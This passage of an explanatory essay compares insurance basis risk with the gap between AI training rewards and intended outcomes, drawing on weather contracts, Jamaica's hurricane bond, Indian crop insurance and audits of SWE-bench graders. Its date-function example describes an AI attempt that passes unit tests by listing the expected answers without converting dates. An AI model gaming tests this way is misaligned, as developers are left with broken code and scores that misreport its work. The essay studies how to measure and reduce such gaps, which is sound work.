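# Basis risk between the reward signal and the intended outcome in AI training

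## What basis risk is and what corresponds to it in AI training

Basis risk is the risk that a financial contract pays more or less than the loss its buyer wanted to cover. It arises wherever payment depends on a stand-in for the loss, such as the rainfall at one weather station. *Basis risk and weather hedging effectiveness* (Woodard and Garcia, 2008), a study of the American corn market, defines it as the risk that the payoffs of a hedging instrument "do not correspond to the underlying exposures". A hedge is a position that offsets a loss elsewhere, and the exposure is the real loss or gain at stake.

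AI training has a similar structure. A developer wants a model to do something useful, such as write software that works. Training needs a number, so the developer supplies a score that approximates how well the model does it. The score can be high when the result is bad and low when the result is good. Insurers have ways to define, measure and reduce such gaps, and much of their method also applies to AI.

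### A contract on temperature

Heating fuel dealers earn less in a warm winter. *Weather Or Not* (Davey, 2025), a trade article for these dealers, describes weather derivatives as a way to make up the lost profit. A weather derivative is a contract whose value depends on a weather measurement, which for heating is usually the heating degree day. Under the American rule, given in the National Weather Service's *Heating and Cooling Degree Days*, a day counts for one heating degree day for each degree that the average of its high and low temperatures is below 65°F, and for none if the average is 65°F or higher. A day with a high of 33°F and a low of 25°F averages 29°F, so it counts for 36. The index is the total for the whole winter and is higher in a colder winter.

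One real contract of this kind is CME Group's *US Seasonal Strip Weather Heating Degree Day (HDD)*, which can run from November to March and is worth $20 for every degree day in the index. The exchange also lists options on it. A put option pays when the index ends below an agreed level, the strike:

payout = number of contracts × $20 × max(strike − index, 0)

If the index ends above the strike, the bracketed term is zero and the buyer gets nothing. Agricultural insurance uses the same formula. In *Phenology Information Contributes to Reduce Temporal Basis Risk*, Dalhaus, Musshoff and Finger (2018) built a drought contract for German wheat growers that pays a fixed amount for each millimetre by which rainfall over a sensitive growth period falls below the strike.

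In a made-up example, a fuel seller works in a town 40 miles from the airport whose thermometer the contract uses. A normal winter brings 4,000 degree days to both places, and the seller loses $200 of profit for every degree day the town falls below that. The seller buys ten put options with a strike of 4,000, each of which pays $20 for every degree day the airport falls below the strike. The options would offset the loss exactly if the town and the airport always had the same number of degree days. In a mild winter, the airport records 3,700 degree days, so the options pay 10 × $20 × 300 = $60,000. The town records only 3,600, so the seller loses $200 × 400 = $80,000. The seller is $20,000 short, before counting the price of the options (the premium).

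A small temperature difference is enough to produce that shortfall. November to March has 151 days, so 100 degree days is about two thirds of a degree Fahrenheit per day. The difference between town and airport causes trouble only if it varies from one winter to the next, because the seller calculates the loss from the town's own normal winter. Rohrer, of the Swiss company Meteodat, notes that the firms on the other side of such deals often point to a high correlation between the station and the buyer's location, but the distribution of the leftover differences usually matters more to the buyer.

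In a worse winter, the airport might record 4,050 degree days and the town 3,700. The seller then loses $60,000 and receives no payout, which is downside basis risk. If the airport instead records 3,700 and the town has its normal 4,000, the seller collects $60,000 without having had a loss, which is upside basis risk.

### Why insurers pay on an index at all

An ordinary policy pays for the loss itself, so someone has to visit the farm, inspect the damage and estimate its value. This loss adjustment can cost more than a small farm's premium would cover. Dalhaus and colleagues point out that an index contract pays quickly and cheaply because it needs only a weather record. They also stress that under ordinary insurance, the farmer knows far more than the insurer about the crop's condition and may look after it less carefully. With an index, both sides see the same rainfall figures and neither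 can influence the rainfall.

The drawback of these contracts is that payments may not match losses. An insurer may pay people who lost nothing, but the greater cost falls on the buyer, who can pay premiums for years and then receive nothing after a ruined harvest. Dalhaus and colleagues call basis risk a significant obstacle to farmers buying these contracts.

### One bond and two hurricanes

Governments buy index contracts too. Jamaica's was a catastrophe bond, in which investors put up money, earn a high rate of interest on it, and lose some or all of it to the insured party if a specified disaster happens. The bond, which the World Bank (2024) arranged, provided $150 million of cover against named storms for four hurricane seasons and paid investors a risk margin of 7% a year. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024) reports that the contract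 divided the country into 19 areas, each with its own pressure threshold, and paid out only if the storm's central air pressure fell below the threshold in at least one of them. Lower pressure usually means stronger wind.

Hurricane Beryl arrived within months. Its centre passed 15 to 20 nautical miles south of the Jamaican coast on 3 July 2024, according to the official American report, *Hurricane Beryl* (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025). The report counts four deaths in Jamaica and puts damage and loss there at $995 million. The authorities declared the whole island a disaster area. The bond paid nothing, Fortune reported in *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). Robert Muir-Wood of the risk-modelling firm Moody's told the magazine that the pressure was one or two millibars too high for a payout in one or two zones. Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre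 for Disaster Protection in London, gives a wider margin, finding that a track 15 km further north or a pressure 10 millibars lower would have released at least $45 million.

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with a central pressure of 892 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025), making it one of the most powerful Atlantic landfalls on record. It killed 45 people in Jamaica and caused about $8.8 billion in losses there, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). This time the bond paid in full. The World Bank (2025) explained that an outside calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, had used the storm's pressure and path as the National Hurricane Center reported them. The payout therefore didn't require a damage assessment. The agent confirmed it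 nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), and the money went out on 1 December, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025). The $150 million covered less than 2% of the losses, but it was the limit Jamaica had bought, and the government also had other insurance and credit lines.

Commentators disagree about whether Beryl was a case of basis risk. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, You's article for actuaries, uses the two storms to illustrate accepting basis risk in exchange for speed. The Vulnerable Twenty Group, which represents countries highly exposed to climate change, complained that the rigid trigger protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. In Fortune, Michael Bennett of the World Bank answered critics by saying, "The parameter isn’t the fine print, it is the print."

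Meenan argues that Beryl was not a basis risk event. The bond was for losses of a size modeled to occur about once in 42 years, and Beryl ranked only about fifth among the storms of the past 25 years by cost as a share of GDP. But that ranking uses an early estimate of roughly $200 million, or 1.1% of GDP. At the same ratio, the later figure of $995 million would be more than 5% of GDP, well above the 2.6% that Meenan gives for Hurricane Dean in 2007. This weakens the argument that Beryl was not rare enough to trigger the bond. Meenan's stronger evidence is that Jamaica's finance ministry had said publicly that it did not expect every storm to trigger every instrument.

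The disagreement is about the exposure, meaning which losses Jamaica wanted to cover. Beryl counts as a loss without a payout if Jamaica wanted cover for any hurricane that does serious damage, but perhaps not if it wanted cover only for the rarest disasters. Nobody can tell from the pressure readings which of these it wanted. AI developers face the same difficulty whenever they have a precise score and only a vague idea of what it is for.

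### How a score trains a model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and samples from them. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each request. The reward signal, or score, is the number that training pushes up, regardless of what produces it.

Often another model produces it. In the standard method that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

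probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons between them. Some developers replace the human judges with an AI. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check the answer directly instead of using a reward model.

A grader is any procedure that marks an output, such as a set of software tests, a checklist or a judging model. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a written rule, called a resolution rule, for deciding when a task counts as solved. Developers use benchmarks mostly to compare finished models, but a developer who keeps whichever version of a model does best on a benchmark is using that benchmark as a reward.

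In one round of training, the request might be for a function that converts dates from several formats into one standard format. The policy produces eight attempts. The grader runs unit tests, which are short programs that compare the function's results with known answers, and gives an attempt 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Three attempts pass, so the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. A common scheme subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.625 for the three that passed and −0.375 for the five that failed. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make each attempt more or less probable, in proportion to these numbers. It moves on to the next request and repeats the process many thousands of times. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

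Now suppose that one of the three passing attempts cannot convert dates and instead contains a list of the test inputs and their expected answers. The adjustment gives it the same +0.625 as the two attempts that work. Suppose also that one of the five failures converts every date correctly but ran past the time limit because the machine was busy. Training makes that attempt less likely.

### Matching the two sides

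Wang and colleagues represent the developer's true objective and the score as separate functions of the same output, and call the true objective minus the score the "proxy gap". The fuel seller's $20,000 is a gap of the same form, and the other parts of the two arrangements also correspond.

| Index insurance | AI training | The fuel seller | The date function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Score | Degree days at the airport | Result of the unit tests |
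| Exposure | Intended outcome | Profit lost in a warm winter | Correct conversion of users' dates |
| Settlement rule | Grading rule | $200 for each degree day below 4,000 | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Station | Training setting | The airport | The requests and test inputs in training |
| Contract period | Time of grading | November to March | Straight after the attempt |
| Loss without a payout | False pass: a bad output gets the reward | Warm town, cold airport | The list of test answers |
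| Payout without a loss | False fail: a good output is refused the reward | Normal town, warm airport | The correct function that ran out of time |

In the last two rows, a loss corresponds to a bad output, and a payout corresponds to a refused reward, even though a payout looks more like a reward. An insurance payout is supposed to follow a loss, just as a refused reward is supposed to follow a bad output. The dangerous case in both settings is the one where something went wrong and the measurement failed to register it.

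The correspondence also holds numerically. If the outcome is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and the score is 1 if the output is rewarded and 0 if it is not, then outcome minus score is −1 for a false pass and +1 for a false fail. The matching quantity in insurance is payout minus loss, which was −$20,000 in the seller's mild winter. A negative number means that things are worse than the measurement suggests.

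Insurers also sort basis risk by its cause. Dalhaus and colleagues distinguish three components, using slightly different names from those here. Definitional basis risk arises when the rule measures something other than what the buyer or developer wants. For example, the seller's profit also depends on fuel prices, and the date tests don't measure whether another programmer could maintain the code. Spatial basis risk arises when the measurement comes from one place or setting and the exposure lies in another, as with the airport and the town, or with a reward model trained on short chat replies that then has to score legal documents. Temporal basis risk arises when the measurement comes at the wrong time or covers the wrong period. For example, a warm October costs the seller money outside the contract's months, and a fault in the date function may not show until the next leap year.

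This section adapts the concept of basis risk to AI training. AI researchers have no established literature under that name and study the gap between the reward signal and the intended outcome as reward misspecification or reward hacking. Matching terms don't show that a finding about rainfall contracts also holds for AI, so each method has to be tested again in the new setting.

The main reason for caution is that a trained model can change its score, even without intending to, whereas a farmer cannot change the rain. In the example above, training made the list of test answers more probable simply because it had passed. An insurer can estimate basis risk from decades of weather records and expect next year to be roughly similar. A developer who measures the gap between score and outcome before training cannot expect it to stay similar, because training may move the policy towards the outputs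 on which the two disagree.

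## Stating the intended outcome and checking the grading rule against it

The argument over what Jamaica's bond was meant to cover came after the storm. A developer can address the same question before training by writing down the intended outcome and the rule that determines the score, then listing the cases where the two differ. These cases make up the definitional basis risk. More data doesn't reduce it, because running the same unit tests another thousand times gives no information about code they don't cover.

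For the date function, the list would include the hard-to-maintain code and the busy machine already mentioned, and any date format that appears in users' files but not in the tests.

Insurers look for the same kind of mismatch. *Overcoming Basis Risk in Parametric Insurance*, a 2021 article in *Bimaquest*, traces it to the choice of weather variable, the index built on that variable, or the payout method. For example, a crop may die in a dry spell under a contract whose index doesn't account for dry spells. The Index Insurance Forum's *What is basis risk?* attributes such cases to poor product design and recommends testing the contract's parameters.

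### Angela's drought cover

People can disagree about when an index contract ought to pay even if they agree on every measurement. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016), a paper for the World Bank, therefore splits basis risk in two. Insured peril basis risk compares payments with losses from the cause named in the contract. The standard is what a policyholder who understands the basic idea but not the small print could reasonably expect. Production smoothing basis risk compares payments with all the farmer's production losses, whatever the cause. An insurer has promised to cover only the named cause, so it will look at insured peril basis risk. A donor who pays for the scheme to reduce poverty also has to look at production smoothing basis risk.

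In their example, Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana, bought insurance against a shortage of rain. Payouts depended on the dry days and missing rainfall recorded at a gauge two kilometres from her field. She paid 100 cedis for 1,000 cedis of cover and, feeling protected, borrowed money for better seed, fertiliser and pesticides. Locusts damaged the maize early in the season, and floods destroyed it before harvest. The insurance paid nothing because there had been no shortage of rain, and Angela still had to repay the loan.

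The contract did not fail in terms of insured peril basis risk, because the seller had advertised drought cover and there was no drought, but it was the worst possible result in terms of production smoothing basis risk. Angela still plans to renew because drought has caused most of the farm's losses over the past ten years. A contract that leaves a great deal uncovered can still be worth having, as long as the buyer knows what it leaves out. Morsink and colleagues are harsher about an insurer that sells drought cover just because it is easier to design, in a place where floods do most of the damage.

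In insurance, the loss could be defined as animals or equipment, the harvest, or the money a family has to spend, and each could be measured as a quantity or a value. Payouts meant to replace dead cattle should be compared with cattle deaths, but payouts made early so that herders can keep their animals alive may be better compared with what the herders spend. An AI developer has a similar choice between counting the bugs a model fixes, the hours it saves an engineer and the money it saves a company.

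Both of Angela's questions apply to a grader, which also has an advertised subject, the task as the model receives it. The insured peril question is whether the score measures success at the task as written, and the production smoothing question is whether that success gives the developer what they want. If the score doesn't match the written task, someone has to correct the tests or the wording. But even perfect tests won't help if the written task isn't what the developer needs. The developer then has to ask for something else or knowingly accept the gap.

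### How SWE-bench settles a task

Software offers the best evidence on both questions because several groups have audited the same few benchmarks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a public report of a fault or missing feature on the code-hosting site GitHub. A human programmer has already dealt with the issue in a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually comes with new tests. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to produce its own change, or patch.

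The task then counts as solved only if the patch passes every test in two hidden sets, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass before the fix and should still pass after it, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

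*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django crashed when someone submitted a date with an enormous year, month or day, and the goal stated in the issue was to stop the crash. The hidden test requires the repaired function to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as Django already did with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

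This happens because programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, and the benchmark's makers then used them to judge every possible fix, much as a weather contract uses an airport thermometer installed for pilots. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad cases by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a sound task as one in which every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. This is a strict version of the insured peril question. A task that meets this definition has no false passes or false fails relative to the instruction, but the instruction may still ask for the wrong thing.

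### What the audits found

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 Verified problems, the ones its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

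One of the narrow tests belongs to a task about pylint, a program that checks Python code. The test file imports a function named get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has wide tests. The original pull request dealt with three issues and the hidden tests cover all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

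The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems that o3 found hard. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI models read the description and tests for all 500 problems. Together, the models flagged 23% as overspecified, meaning that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On problems already known to be overspecified or sound, the models had caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

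They then checked the flags by running patches against looser tests. An AI model loosened the suspect requirements, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, taken from 30 leading systems, now passed. Easier tests will always pass some more patches, so they also made the AI loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% of failed patches then passed. A patch that passes a looser test can still be wrong in the part that was loosened, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of wrongly failed patches. Still, the difference between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the rejected patches worked.

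OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the training data had included the benchmark's problems or their solutions. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests needed a parameter, edit_only, that the issue did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning linked it to a particular Django release. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text word for word.

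A patch the model has memorised may work perfectly, so passing it isn't strictly a false pass. The score is right if the developer only wants that bug fixed, but too high if the developer wants to know whether the model can fix new bugs. Overspecified tests make this worse because they require details that aren't in the issue, which a model can supply if it has memorised the original fix. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

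OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, after a second audit. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public, and the best pass rate on those rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their reviews put the number of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

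If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model scores 80.3%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. So some broken tasks can still be passed, and whether a flaw makes the score too high or too low depends on the flaw. The table sorts the main kinds of flaw. The misleading description comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and the last two examples come from Dan and colleagues.

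| Flaw | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict (narrow) tests | Pylint tests import a function by a name the issue never gives | False fail |
| Unstated requirements (wide tests) | SymPy tests cover three issues, but the description covers one | False fail |
| Misleading description | The task asks for one space, and the test expects two | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | Tests check only how a new cache handles errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes | False pass |
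| Leaked solution | The instruction names the block of code to change | A pass that overstates the model's ability |

Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark, changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. By their count, 403 of these had defects that make correct solutions fail, 56 had leaked solutions or insufficient tests, and 21 fitted neither group. More than half of the 403 had problems with the grading software or its environment that were unrelated to the task's wording, such as a missing component that made a test impossible to run.

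OpenAI's audit of Verified started from tasks that a strong model kept failing. An audit that starts there will mostly find false fails, so it can't show that false fails are seven times as common as false passes. Finding false passes requires examining work that passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-ABS* by writing plausible but wrong patches and then adding tests to catch them. Aggarwal and Hu report that these stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems.

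In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used mathematical proof to check code. They turned each of the 500 Verified issues into a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. A computer can check a program against this specification for every permitted input, not just the inputs someone thought to test. About a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test turned out to be flawed.

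Proof moves definitional basis risk into the specification instead of removing it. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification, it solved 95.1% of the tasks, up from 85.0%. When the model had to write its own, the success rate did not improve, and only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed specified only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informally expressed intention. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification can still differ from the intended outcome, as the terms of Angela's contract did.

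### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The production smoothing question needs a different kind of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, supplied some in March 2026. It asked whether maintainers, the people who run a software project and decide which changes to merge into its main code, would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

METR recruited four maintainers from three projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch.

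Maintainers judge patches inconsistently, so METR measured the inconsistency too. It slipped in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of the issues would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR summarizes the result as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The acceptance rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score across successive models, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the effect mostly disappears when the sample includes only models that were the best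 of their time.

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. In terms of Angela's insurance, only poor quality is clearly a production smoothing problem, since the tests were never meant to measure style. The other two are insured peril failures, because the two sets of tests are there to check that a patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that many rejections were for basic functional errors. The mix of reasons varied by model. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, and the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality.

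METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and could not revise their work after feedback, whereas a human contributor normally can. It thinks that better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks that a project usually runs on new code, and they ignored the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests, which favoured the AI. Some maintainers may also have recognised the old human patches.

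METR's 24-point figure assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests, an assumption that deserves more doubt than METR gives it. METR had checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid work wrongly failed on only one issue. But the 31 were not a random sample, and Aggarwal and Hu's later results suggest that wrongly failed patches are much more common. If so, the true gap in the overall rates is smaller than 24 points, because maintainers would have accepted some of the failed patches. This doesn't affect the comparison among patches that passed, where maintainers also accepted AI work less often than human work.

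A maintainer's decision is only a stand-in for useful code. It works better for a developer who wants a model to contribute to large shared projects than for someone who needs a script to run once. Some benchmark designers now try to include more of a reviewer's judgement in the grading rule. *Senior SWE-Bench* (Snorkel AI, 2026) bases its score on tests of whether the code runs correctly and on several measures of quality drawn from the existing codebase's conventions. An AI agent adapts the tests to each solution. This score covers more of what a team wants from a patch, but the rule is harder to state exactly.

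### A contract that settles on an AI leaderboard

Prediction markets need rules that strangers will accept when money is at stake, and some of their contracts now settle on AI scores. *TOPMODEL* sets the rules for one such contract on Kalshi, an American exchange. The contract pays $1 if a named model ranks first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on a given date. Kalshi breaks ties for first place by higher Arena score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release date. The contract still covers a model that has been renamed, and later corrections to the leaderboard don't count. If nobody can determine the result on the day, the exchange's rulebook lets Kalshi decide the payout.

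This rule is more complete than most AI graders' rules, but it omits a choice that could change the winner. The leaderboard can apply style control, which removes the advantage an answer gets from its length and formatting. Kalshi's terms don't specify whether to use the ranking with or without it. Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, a contract on the same leaderboard for 6 July 2026, uses the ranking without style control. Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?* uses the ranking with style control, read at noon. Two people who bet on the "top" model could both be right about the models and get different results.

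The rule also leaves out most of what people mean by the best model. The ranking comes from anonymous votes in which people compare two answers, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, so it measures which answers people prefer, not whether a patch works or what it costs. The rule also doesn't limit how many versions a company may test before releasing one, and Sacra counts more than 300 pre-release tests on the platform. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* is a better bet on programming ability because it settles on the coding average of another benchmark, LiveBench. Companies that tie for first place in that market share the payout, so Kalshi treats ties differently in its two markets.

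### A checklist for a resolution rule

These cases suggest five questions for a developer to answer in writing before using a score as a reward.

1. What counts as success? The developer should describe the outcome without mentioning the tests, and only then write the rule. Aggarwal and Hu's question is a good check: if several competent programmers read the task but not the tests, and each wrote a correct solution, would all of them pass? The developer should also ask what bad solution could pass. Dan and colleagues required the instruction to state every new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original programmer achieved it. A second engineer then had to solve the task from the revised text alone, and they kept the revision only if that solution passed.

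2. Who decides? It may be a set of tests, a judging model, a maintainer or an exchange, and the rule should settle whose verdict stands when two of them disagree. A human judge needs a baseline as well, given that METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

3. Which version? The answer should cover the model, the tasks, the tests, the software they run on, any leaderboard setting and the time of reading. A score on the 731 original tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, is not comparable with a score on the 642 that Dan and colleagues kept.

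4. How many attempts? If a model has an even chance of success on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time, and in all four about 6% of the time. The rule should also settle whether the model may see feedback and try again, which METR's models could not.

5. What happens to ambiguous cases? Ties, timeouts, faulty test machines and instructions with two reasonable readings will all turn up. The developer can exclude them, count them as failures or send them to a person, but should choose before seeing which choice improves the score. For the date function, an attempt that runs out of time on a busy machine could get a second run instead of a 0. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish the record of such decisions, including audit results, the hidden requirements in the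 tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

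## Measuring the gap from paired scores and outcomes

To measure how often a score misses the intended outcome, a developer needs paired data, meaning a set of outputs with both a score and a trusted judgement of the outcome. The equivalent in crop insurance is a set of seasons with known payouts and harvests.

The insurer has records of payouts, but harvest data is harder to get. Morsink and colleagues describe two methods. In the classification method, a surveyor asks farmers which of the past ten years were good and which were bad, because people remember that more reliably than quantities. The statistical method uses yields recorded each season, and Morsink and colleagues prefer it wherever such records exist. With either method, the analyst has to pool many similar contracts, because it would take decades to see whether a single contract that pays about once in ten years pays at the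 right times, and farming would have changed by then.

With a grader, collecting outcomes takes far more work than collecting scores. Outcomes require a trusted judgement, which might come from maintainers, as in METR's study, from a more thorough set of tests, or from several people who mark each output independently. This judgement will also contain errors, and a careless analyst will blame them on the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of graders and their mistakes, gives an example from a collection of short programming exercises. Researchers used extended tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had accepted, but on inspection only about half of the programs flagged by the extended tests were wrong.

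The sample also has to include both outputs that passed and outputs that failed. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% turned out to be correct. Calculating the chance that a correct answer fails would also require knowing how many correct answers the grader accepted, but the auditors only looked at rejections.

### Clarke's two-by-two table

*A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2011) simplifies the problem to a loss that either happens or doesn't and an index that either pays or doesn't. The four possible outcomes form a two-by-two table, which can be filled in from three probabilities. The probability of a loss is p, the probability that the index pays is q, and the probability that a loss happens and the index doesn't pay is r. The other three cells follow because the rows and columns have to add up.

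| | Index does not pay | Index pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1 − q − r | q + r − p | 1 − p |
| Loss | r | p − r | p |
| Total | 1 − q | q | 1 |

If the index had nothing to do with the loss, the probability of a loss without a payout would simply be the two separate probabilities multiplied together, p(1 − q). An informative index has to leave losses unpaid less often than that, so Clarke requires

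r < p(1 − q)

This is the same as requiring the index to pay more often when there is a loss than when there isn't. The index pays in a share (p − r)/p of the cases with a loss and in a share (q + r − p)/(1 − p) of the cases without one. The requirement is therefore

(p − r)/p > (q + r − p)/(1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by p(1 − p) gives p − r − p² + pr > pq + pr − p². The terms p² and pr cancel, which leaves p − r > pq, or r < p(1 − q).

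For a grader, with refused rewards in place of payouts, Clarke's condition means that it refuses bad outputs more often than good ones. Statisticians call the difference between those two rates Youden's index, or J. In Clarke's symbols it is

J = [p(1 − q) − r] / [p(1 − p)]

J also equals 1 minus the false-pass rate (the share of bad outputs that pass) minus the false-fail rate (the share of good outputs that fail). A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0.

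*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for AI training, using a model of a policy trained on a grader that makes random mistakes. If J is above 0, training drives out the bad answers. If J is 0, training favors neither good nor bad answers, and if J is below 0, the bad answers take over. Clarke's condition for a usable insurance index therefore also identifies which graders can improve a policy, at least when their mistakes are random.

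Experiments roughly agree, according to Gupta and Joshi. One team flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which lowers J to 0.2, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But a J above 0 doesn't guarantee success, since another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the team flipped 30%, a J of 0.4. The kind of error matters too. In a programming experiment with J held at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards.

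### What the Indian rainfall contracts paid

India's Weather Based Crop Insurance Scheme covered 9 million farmers with subsidised contracts on a rainfall index. It is one of the few schemes with enough data to fill in Clarke's table. Morsink and colleagues use 2,430 cases from the scheme, covering 270 products in one state over nine years. They call a year bad if the yield was 30% of its average or less, and a payout significant if it exceeded the commercial premium.

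| | No significant payout | Significant payout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 1,481 | 801 | 2,282 |
| Bad year | 75 | 73 | 148 |
| Total | 1,556 | 874 | 2,430 |

Their main indicator is the probability of catastrophic basis risk, the chance of getting no payout after a catastrophic loss. When the crop failed almost completely, the insurance had a 51% chance (75/148) of paying nothing useful.

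In Clarke's terms, p is 148/2,430 = 0.061, q is 874/2,430 = 0.360 and r is 75/2,430 = 0.031. An index unrelated to the harvest would have an r of p(1 − q) = 0.039, so this one was only slightly informative. It made a significant payout in 49% of bad years and 35% of good years, which gives a J of 0.14. Bad years made up 8.4% of the years with a significant payout, compared with 6.1% of all years. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because one drought can ruin the harvest in many districts at once, which makes the 148 bad years much weaker evidence than 148 independent events would be.

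Morsink and colleagues also report 33% for the same indicator and scheme, using the statistical method. They use kernel regression, which estimates the probability of a payout at each level of yield by averaging over cases with similar yields and giving the closest ones the most weight. At 30% of the average yield, the estimated probability of a payout is 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of getting nothing.

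The two figures differ because the 33% counts any payout, however small, whereas the 51% ignores payouts smaller than the premium. The 33% also applies to a yield of exactly 30% of the average, while the 51% covers all yields from there down to total loss. The regression makes better use of the data and lets the analyst move the threshold. But a farmer who loses the harvest and gets back less than the premium has hardly been insured, so the 51% is closer to what most people would want to know. When a grader gives partial credit, the developer also has to choose a threshold, which determines whether a score of 0.9 for a bad output counts as a refusal.

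The other World Bank indicator is about how much the insurance pays:

catastrophic performance ratio = average payout after a catastrophic loss / commercial premium

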